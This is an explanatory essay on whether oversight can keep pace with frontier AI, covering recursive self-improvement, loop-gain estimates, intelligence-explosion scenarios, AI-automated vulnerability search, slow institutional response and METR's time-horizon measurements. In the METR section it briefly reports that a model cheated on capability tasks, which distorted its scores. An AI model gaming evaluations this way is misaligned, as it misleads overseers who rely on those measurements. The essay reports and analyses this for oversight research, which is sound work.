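# Can oversight keep pace with frontier AI? Self-reinforcing capability growth, automated attack search and slow institutions

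## The argument and the terms it uses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long computer tasks without step-by-step instruction. A handful of companies build them, but oversight is spread across those companies' safety staff, the security teams of every organisation that runs software, regulators, courts and legislatures. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the position of these overseers as an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities improve quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly, so governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

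According to one argument, this dilemma could get much worse because AI progress may speed up further AI progress and attackers can use the resulting systems. The argument consists of five separate claims.

1. AI capability feeds back into AI progress: better systems help researchers to build the next ones sooner.
2. The same capability automates the search for weaknesses in software, in identity systems (the passwords, credentials and permissions that control who may do what on a computer) and in software supply chains.
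3. Detecting harm, repairing it and writing rules against it all depend on human steps, and those steps do not speed up equally.
4. The gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can detect and correct can therefore widen.
5. Planners should test their plans against unusually fast progress and unusually large harm, as well as against the median forecast.

The first three claims are mostly empirical. Measurements could confirm or refute them, although AI companies hold much of the relevant data. The widening gap is an inference that depends on how fast each side is moving. The last claim is advice, and measurement alone can't establish it because it also depends on what preparation costs and how much people mind being caught unprepared. A critic can therefore accept some of the claims and reject others. Someone might accept everything about automated attacks but doubt that AI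 will ever speed up its own development, or accept the whole diagnosis but think the proposed preparations are a waste of money.

### Feedback, and the many things people call self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good gave a classic statement of the feedback idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more probable than not that all this would happen within the twentieth century.

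Good's date was wrong, and his "unquestionably" was too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the explosion might not follow. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and a scarce input, such as computing power for experiments, may delay the work however clever the designer is. For the explosion to happen, an AI system that designs its successor has to improve it by enough to offset both, and Good's definition doesn't guarantee that.

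In a feedback loop, what a system produces today becomes an input to what it produces tomorrow. Most technologies have one (engineers design computers on computers), so few would dispute the first claim in its weakest form. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop held in July 2025 with people from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Toner and colleagues found that the companies already use their best models to build better ones, often before the public sees those models. Some observers think this is the beginning of Good's loop, while others think it is closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets. The two camps disagree about how strong the loop is, and Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the question because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

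Loose vocabulary makes the disagreement harder to follow. Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, means AI systems helping to create better AI systems, which then help to create still better ones. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that some writers apply the phrase to any feedback at all, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only to improvement that runs without people. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic uses "full" recursive self-improvement in the last sense, to mean systems that can build their own successors entirely.

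*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and distinguishes bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed external standard, from open-ended self-improvement, where the system also changes the standard or the process of improvement. Nearly all the papers study bounded refinement, with a person still auditing the results. The survey's coverage is limited where it matters most, inside the frontier companies, because outsiders can see that work only through what the companies publish, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

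Two more terms describe how strong the feedback is. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. It depends on the loop gain, which is the percentage rise in AI progress that results when a one per cent rise passes once round the loop. The threshold is a loop gain of one. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that the loop gain is now below one but rising.

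"Intelligence explosion" usually means that AI-driven research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses the term in this sense. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for a more extreme case, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. A burst that delivered five years of progress in six months and then stalled would meet the policy paper's definition but not the economists'. A regulator would still have to do five years' work in those six months.

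### Attack, repair and the human steps between

An attacker who finds a flaw in software can sometimes use it to break in. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Attackers can also get in through the software supply chain, meaning the outside code, maintainers, build tools and distribution services that a piece of software depends on.

A shortage of skilled attackers long limited the number of attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people who hunt for software flaws lost their relevance after about three years on average, and turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks. If an AI system can do this slow, specialised work, the number of attacks no longer depends on the number of experts. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, makes the same point in terms of cost, arguing that a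 motivated individual with a frontier model can now replicate what once took an intelligence service.

Defenders have the same tools. The Council's analysis also credits the most capable models with hardening critical software faster than human teams could. Its concern is that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. That is a sensible reason to expect trouble, but it is not a measurement, and it is weaker where a defender can search a whole program before an attacker gets to it. Automated search could favour either side, and much depends on what happens after somebody finds a flaw.

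Time to exploit runs from the public disclosure of a flaw, or the release of its patch, to the flaw's first known use in an attack. Response time runs from a harmful event or new capability to when a measure against it takes effect. A defender whose repair takes effect before the first attack is safe from that flaw. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that defenders can no longer assume, as they used to, that they will have time to make the repair.

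Response time is hard to shorten through automation because it is the sum of several stages, and AI may not speed up all of them. Suppose a hospital needs ten days to learn of a flaw, ten to get a fix, and thirty to test and install it on machines that staff cannot simply switch off. If AI makes the first two stages ten times faster, the total falls from 50 days to 32, and even if it makes them instantaneous, the total is still 30.

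Rule-making works the same way, with consultation, votes and appeals in place of testing, and some of the delay is deliberate because it exists to catch mistakes. But the third claim describes current arrangements, which could change. For example, the hospital could install some repairs automatically and accept that this would occasionally break a machine.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

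A quantity grows exponentially when the time it takes to double stays constant, although people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". If this doubling time shrinks, growth is faster than exponential. The table shows the month in which a capability that starts at 1 reaches each level. The numbers are invented, and the first doubling takes 12 months in every row.

| Pattern of growth | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 8 | Level 16 | Level 32 |
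|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: every doubling takes 12 months | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
| Accelerating: doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months | 12 | 18 | 22 | 25 | 27.4 |
| Accelerating: each doubling takes half as long as the one before | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22.5 | 23.25 |

When each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the intervals add up to 24 months. Mathematically, capability becomes infinite at month 24, which is what the economists mean by an intelligence explosion. No real quantity can become infinite, so some limit would have to break the pattern before then. In the middle row, growth also keeps speeding up, but there is no such date because the sum of the intervals, 12 + 6 + 4 + 3 + 2.4 + ..., grows without limit.

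Steady growth can also be fast. A capability that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years. At month 12, an observer who knew only these levels could not tell which row described the world.

Even a clearly shrinking doubling time would not show that AI was the cause, because companies might have bought more chips or hired more researchers. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) analyzes a mathematical model of AI development and concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. Heavy spending can produce fast progress while the feedback remains weak, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying can start so slowly that it looks like ordinary improvement. Although this result comes from a model rather than data, it is a good reason to distrust arguments that infer the strength of feedback from capability growth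 alone.

### How a gap opens without any feedback

Now suppose that AI contributes nothing to AI research and that progress is steady. The ability of AI systems to find and use weaknesses doubles every 12 months, while the capacity of institutions to detect and repair the damage doubles every 24 months. Both start at 1. The levels are 4 and 2 after two years, 16 and 4 after four years, and 64 and 8 after six years. The ratio between them rises from 1 to 8 even though neither growth rate changes, so a widening gap requires only that the rates differ.

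Slow institutions might instead always catch up completely, but two years late. Under the same steady growth, they would always be ready for one quarter of the current capability. The ratio of current capability to what they are ready for would stay at 4, but the difference would keep growing, from 3 (4 against 1) to 6 (8 against 2) to 12 (16 against 4). Whether this counts as a widening gap depends on how harm relates to capability, and people who talk about institutions "falling behind" seldom specify whether they mean the ratio or the difference.

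Feedback matters more in this second case. In the middle row of the table, a two-year delay spans between three and four doublings by month 24, and more after that. A fixed delay that was tolerable under steady growth therefore becomes intolerable, even though no one has slowed down.

A good argument against an intelligence explosion therefore does not remove the worry about oversight. Lawyers and historians of technology have long discussed law's tendency to lag behind invention, known as the pacing problem, without assuming that technology improves itself. Conversely, if detection and repair sped up as much as attack did, even strongly self-reinforcing capability growth would not open a gap between them.

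### Median, mean and tail

Flood defence shows why a planner might consider more than the most likely outcome. A town has 100 years of records for its river. The river did no damage in 90 of those years, damage worth 1 million in each of nine years, and damage worth 200 million in one year, when it wrecked the town centre. The median, the middle value when the years are ranked by damage, is zero. The mean, total damage divided by the number of years, is 2.09 million a year. The tail is the set of least likely outcomes at one end of the distribution, and here a single year in the tail accounts for about 96% of all the damage.

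The sensible height for a flood wall depends on how likely large floods are, what they would destroy and what each extra metre of wall costs. Planning for the median year would lead an engineer to build no wall, and planning for the worst flood imaginable would bankrupt the town.

In AI forecasts, the tail that matters is the set of unlikely outcomes with unusually fast progress or unusually large harm. The best-known case against expecting either is the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which pictures a future in which people and organisations keep control of AI much as they have of earlier technologies. The essay presents this as the median outcome and attaches no probabilities to it. A reader can agree about the median and still want protection against the tail. The main conflict is over which protections to build, because the essay argues that its view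 leads to fundamentally different measures, and a measure designed for explosive growth in AI capabilities could do harm if that growth never happens.

The flood analogy is weak here because the town has a century of records and nobody has any for an intelligence explosion, so the probabilities are judgements. They are not negligible, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study in which forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective computing power, a measure that combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have strong forecasting track records. Towns build walls against floods far less likely than that. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed widely about the likelihood of extreme scenarios but broadly agreed that they justify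 preparation now, although people who attend a workshop on automated AI research are not a random sample.

A town can prepare for a flood without acting as if it had already arrived. It can store sandbags and decide in advance the river level at which crews will fill them. That river level is a trigger, meaning a measurable condition that sets off a prepared response. A trigger keeps the yearly cost low and reserves expensive measures for years when they are needed. It works only if the gauge is accurate and the crews can finish before the water reaches the houses.

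## How AI progress can speed up further AI progress

Whether AI can drive its own progress depends on how strongly each step of AI development responds to the step before it. Economists measure this kind of response as an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser yields 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat to fertiliser is 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues model AI progress as a network of elasticities, and in their simplest version, the test for self-sustaining acceleration can be worked out by hand.

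### Once round the loop

The model centers on a feedback loop between algorithmic efficiency and capability. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given standard halves. By one simple measure, the training time required to match the early language model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Higher efficiency lets developers train more capable systems on the same chips, and those systems help researchers find algorithmic improvements that raise efficiency again.

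Elasticities multiply along a loop because each step acts on the output of the previous one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% more efficiency gives 2% more capability, and that each 1% more capability makes new improvements arrive 0.3% faster. After one trip round the loop, the original 1% efficiency gain makes improvements arrive 2 × 0.3 = 0.6% faster.

Elasticities add across loops because the effects occur together. Efficiency also affects new improvements directly, since researchers build on earlier ideas but have already used up the easiest ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that this direct elasticity is well below one, and steady progress has required ever more research effort. If the direct elasticity is 0.2 in this example, the total is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

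A 1% rise in efficiency then makes improvements arrive only 0.8% faster, so each year's improvements are a slightly smaller fraction of what already exists, and the growth rate falls toward zero unless someone adds researchers or chips. If the total is exactly one, the growth rate stays constant and efficiency grows exponentially. If it is above one, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and the acceleration sustains itself.

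The loop gain puts the same test into a form that is easier to measure. It divides the strength of the capability loop by one minus the direct elasticity, which in the example gives 0.6 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75. The loop gain and the total elasticity are different numbers, but they cross one at the same moment. Cunningham and colleagues split the loop gain into three factors:

loop gain = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

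The return to research is how much efficiency has grown for each 1% increase in research effort, so it already accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

### Putting numbers into the condition

The response of capability to efficiency is the best measured of the three. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale, and compare models' scores with the computing power used to train them. They estimate the response at about 6.5, meaning that 1% more training compute adds about 0.065 points. They then assume that 1% more efficiency does the same, because a developer who needs half the computing power is in much the same position as one who has twice as much.

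The return to research can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. According to one 2024 estimate, efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at frontier laboratories and the supply of chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.

They have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculate the response that would make the loop gain equal one, which is 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15. This means a one-point gain in capability must raise research productivity by about 15%. Developers need about 15% more efficiency to gain one point, so a smaller rise in productivity wouldn't be enough to produce another full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

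The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no conclusive benefit from AI help. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points, while 15% per point would compound to more than nine. With 9%, the loop gain is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. A 1% rise in efficiency then leads to a further rise of 0.59%, followed by one of 0.35%, and the increases keep shrinking towards zero.

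The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Research also needs chips for experiments, so a fourfold gain in engineers' work doesn't imply a fourfold gain in research. On the other hand, the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest point may have been worth more than the earliest.

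The return to research is also less certain than the round figure of 1 suggests, because published estimates of efficiency growth differ so much. The table changes only efficiency growth. The growth rates are estimates listed by Cunningham and colleagues, and the rest is calculated from them with the other inputs held fixed.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Loop gain |
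|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training of small models) | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training at frontier scale) | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 3-fold (the value in the calibration) | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3.5-fold (all software improvements) | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| 10-fold (all software improvements, a 2026 estimate) | 2.10 | 1.23 |

If the tenfold estimate were right and nothing else had changed, the loop would already be self-sustaining. The second assumption is probably wrong. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return.

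Another way to estimate the missing number suggests a weaker loop. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, the share they spend on running AI systems indicates how much those systems contribute. Older estimates imply that one extra index point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies of the AI system. If a tenth of research spending goes on running AI, a one-point gain raises research effort by only 1.5% to 3%, and the loop gain is between 0.1 and 0.2. For the loop gain to reach one, at least half of all research spending would have to go on running AI systems. Companies do not publish the real share, and the estimates of what a point is worth combine studies of different tasks and older models.

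OpenAI's 100-fold increase also suggests that this share is rising quickly from a low base. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop is strengthening, which is plausible, but neither fact shows how fast. In a research note, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and does not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

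### When AI does most of the research

Even if the loop gain is below one today, it may not stay there as AI takes over more research tasks. Many studies therefore examine what would happen after AI had taken over all of them. Doubling the software's efficiency would then double the number of AI researchers the same chips could run, so the loop gain would equal the return to research. GovAI cites central estimates of that return between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If it stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

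Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the assumption of full automation and asks whether progress would eventually accelerate as AI takes over a growing share of the work. For that to happen, the range of research tasks AI can perform and the amount of work it does per chip must both grow quickly enough. If only the work per chip grows, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If AI only becomes able to perform more kinds of task, the same number of AI workers must be divided among them.

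For the range of tasks, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system succeeds at half the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If long tasks are as rare in research as they are in METR's test set, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend that came from bigger training runs, Tadepalli gets a score of 3.45. Acceleration requires a score above 1, and the score for work per chip is only 1.07.

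Both scores are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. Progress accelerated in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability, because the result depends on the input ranges. Work per chip was the tighter constraint in 80% of the combinations. Progress accelerated in 85% of the fifth of combinations with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

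Two recent calibrations put the return to research almost exactly at the threshold, at 1 and 1.07. Other published estimates range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, so a modest revision of the data could reverse the answer. Tadepalli's optimistic score for the range of tasks also deserves some doubt, because it uses 96 benchmark tasks to represent the work of a whole laboratory. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which are among the strongest reasons to expect the loop to stall.

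### What can weaken the loop

Human judgement is the most familiar bottleneck. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works best where something outside the system can check the result, such as a proof checker or software tests, and worst where the system must evaluate its own results. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Better checking tools could ease this problem, but someone would still have to decide which questions deserve an experiment.

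The few research tasks that still need people limit progress less if other work can substitute for them. Suppose that AI does 90% of research tasks with unlimited speed and people do the remaining 10%. If no task can substitute for another, moving all the researchers to the remaining tasks raises total research at most tenfold. With the degree of substitution in Tadepalli's main calibration, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 370-fold. Knowing that the last 10% of tasks will always need people is therefore little help in estimating how fast research could go.

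The same issue arises with chips for experiments. An AI company might have a million automated researchers but only enough chips to test a few of their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, depending on how they set up the model.

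Whether software improvements alone can produce an intelligence explosion depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, which is how GovAI interprets the limited data, software improvements alone cannot produce one. Small experiments can mislead researchers about what will work at frontier scale. But researchers already extrapolate successfully from some very small ones, and an automated laboratory might look for better methods of extrapolation. More historical data won't settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of each.

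Training may also need more chips. Recent evidence shows that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. In the extreme case, capability stops rising once computing power stops growing, however good the algorithms become. But the historical pattern may reflect incentives. Companies that expected ever more chips had little reason to look for methods that work well with few, and they might find such methods if they tried.

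Data could run short as well. GovAI expects the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can also learn from their own attempts that pass a check. Checking takes longer in biology, because experiments have to wait for cells to grow. AI research looks more like coding than biology in this respect, although large training runs can take three months or more, and a new model cannot help build its successor until its own training is finished.

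Even a loop that exceeds one may do so only briefly. Some improvements have low ceilings. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, further optimization can at most double that. Other improvements stall because they speed up only part of a job. If two stages of training cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves, and any further savings must come from the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of brief acceleration a growth spurt.

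An experiment by METR shows how such a spurt might end. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while spending on human contributors kept producing improvements for longer. The agents' result comes from a single run on a single problem, so it illustrates how progress can level off more than it measures AI research in general.

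### Fast research and a slow economy

AI research could accelerate with little effect on most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research.

Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes AI 10% more useful to a hospital, the second 5% and the third 2%. Even if the doublings come faster and faster, the hospital may see little change. Gains could shrink like this if hospital work depends on data that nobody has collected, or on skills that are hard to test automatically.

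A narrow acceleration would probably extend beyond AI research to other work where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as mathematics and much of programming. Attack capabilities may well accelerate too, because a program that looks for security flaws can often test whether a suspected flaw is real. Meanwhile, regulators who watch employment or economic growth could see nothing unusual, which would make oversight harder.

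Such a split might not last. An advanced system that optimises benchmarks could discover, say, a way to learn from far fewer examples that might also work for hospitals. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, but this is their judgement, not a result of their calibration.

### Software, chips and money

The discussion so far has treated the number of chips as fixed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds two loops in which AI improves the hardware. The research institute's rough estimates assume that AI has fully automated the relevant work and that neither regulation nor conflict interferes.

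| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Possible gain in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and other software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
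| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, with robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About a hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

The strongest feedback loops are also the slowest. Forethought gives higher odds for chips because past research on them has produced larger gains, with about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research effort. Factories have a simpler advantage, since twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots. Software would probably go first because it is entirely digital and AI companies have all the data on how they do the work.

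A weak software loop therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Forethought's odds of acceleration rise to about 75% with the chip-technology loop added, and to about 90% with all three loops. A software explosion could happen inside one company, but an explosion that needed new factories would start much more gradually and would involve the many companies and countries that supply chipmakers.

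AI progress can also feed itself through revenue, even if AI systems do no research. Better AI earns companies more revenue, which they can spend on chips to improve their AI and run more of it. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that the evidence is stronger for this loop than for the software loop. Frontier companies have increased their computing power three- to fourfold a year, and their revenue has grown four- to fivefold.

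Those growth rates fit the argument but do not prove it, because better algorithms and new customers also raise revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investors, not customers, have paid for most of the spending so far. Spending can therefore grow faster than revenue while investors are hopeful, but the money loop can stop suddenly if they lose confidence. Local opposition can also slow the loop. In the United States, it led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

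Once AI revenue pays for the chips, they are no longer an outside input, and their contribution belongs in the feedback calculation. Cunningham and colleagues left it out of the 0.59 figure because economic loops work more slowly. They also left out a separate loop through the efficiency of running AI systems. Because the effects of these loops add up, several weak loops could together cross the threshold even if none does alone.

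80,000 Hours describes two camps that differ mainly over which feedback loop matters. People who emphasise software tend to expect an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, while those who emphasise chips and robots expect gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. An institution that needs three years to write a rule might cope with the slower scenario.

### Crossing the threshold without a visible jump

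Burtsev's warning against judging feedback from capability growth alone comes from a model that separates how strongly AI feeds back into research from how fast research is going. The model has its own version of the loop gain:

reproduction number = recursive gain × operational closure / frontier hardening

Recursive gain is how much a step in capability could raise research productivity. Operational closure is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after review, testing and training. Frontier hardening is how much harder each step makes the next one. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next when the number combining these three quantities exceeds one, and fade when it is below one.

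In the basic model, adding researchers or chips speeds up progress but does not change this number. If a company doubles its research effort, it gets the benefits of feedback twice as fast but also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so the balance between feedback and difficulty stays the same.

How quickly a small lead grows also depends on the pace of research and on the delay before an improvement leads to better research. Suppose the reproduction number is 1.2, the delay is six months, and progress starts at the slow pace in Burtsev's reference scenario. In Burtsev's equations, a small lead over the expected path would then take about 44 years to double, far too long to show in a benchmark chart. If research became extremely fast while the reproduction number stayed at 1.2, the same lead would double in about 1.9 years. It could not double faster unless the delay also shrank.

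Delay therefore both hides the feedback loop and limits its speed. A regulator who waited for obvious acceleration could see it only long after the threshold had been crossed. Shorter development cycles and AI-generated improvements being kept in the next model more often might be better early signs, but outsiders currently see little of either.

In a scenario that Burtsev calls weakly supercritical, the number starts at 0.75, rises slightly above one as more AI-generated work reaches the next system, then falls again as ideas become harder to find. Even this mild episode cuts the time to an illustrative threshold for superintelligence from 96 years to about 25. Burtsev chose the values to show different kinds of behaviour, and nobody has measured the recursive gain, the closure or the hardening, so these figures are not forecasts.

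Even good measurements from each company might not show when the reproduction number passes 1, the threshold for a sustained acceleration, because laboratories learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's published papers, shared software and departing staff, the number for the pair is 1.1, but an inspector who examined either laboratory by itself would find it below the threshold.

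## What measurements of acceleration show

Nobody can measure the loop gain directly, so researchers measure related things, such as how capable each new AI system is and how much of a laboratory's work AI does. A laboratory could hand most of its coding to AI without its models improving any faster, yet commentators often treat these measures as interchangeable.

### How METR builds a time horizon

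METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark as passed or failed. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed, which gives most of the tasks a length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^steepness)

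An agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task exactly as long as its time horizon. If the steepness of the success curve were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long. Real curves are flatter. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only 70 minutes at 80%.

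A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent with that horizon also may not be able to do two hours of an experienced employee's work, because the people METR timed started each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

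The table gives some of the estimates that METR (2026) published in January, when it enlarged its test set to 228 tasks.

| System | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
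| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours.

### Seven months, four months or 89 days

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January estimates put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period, close to the earlier figure, but at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon would grow roughly 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold in a year.

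The estimates differ mainly because growth sped up, so a longer window mixes slow years with fast ones. The 89-day figure is based on the fewest models, and METR calculated it before the March correction. A later fit to METR's results, reported by the writer Dror Poleg, gives 129 days (just over four months) for the period since 2023, and is probably the best figure for recent growth.

The measured rate of growth also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to its larger test set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, but GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

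*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026), repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could more than double the horizons themselves or cut them by more than half. An error that stretches every task by the same factor shifts all the horizons together, so it doesn't change the doubling time. The reanalysis could not test whether METR happened to time more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and growth look too slow.

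METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task set. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. When an agent passes most of the long tasks, its estimated success rate falls to 50% at a task length where there is little data, so a few results can change the estimate a lot. Cheating also makes the estimates less reliable. In June, METR (2026) detected more of it from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

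On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that the four-month trend has continued, perhaps slightly faster.

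In the same update, models did much worse on tests of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next may be more like these tasks than like a week of well-specified programming.

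### A steady index and an exponential horizon

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark scale that Cunningham and colleagues used. Since 2024 the best score has risen by a roughly steady 14 to 15 points a year, faster than before. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows slightly faster progress, 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

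A steadily rising index can be consistent with an exponentially growing horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb by which about five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. If the index rises 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.0 to 4.3 months. The two measures therefore show much the same trend, but they agree partly because the rule comes from models that METR had already tested.

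Neither unit has a fixed meaning. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks might be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 20-hour to 40-hour tasks. If long tasks mainly require an agent to notice and correct its own mistakes, for example, a modest improvement in that skill could multiply the horizon while barely changing the index.

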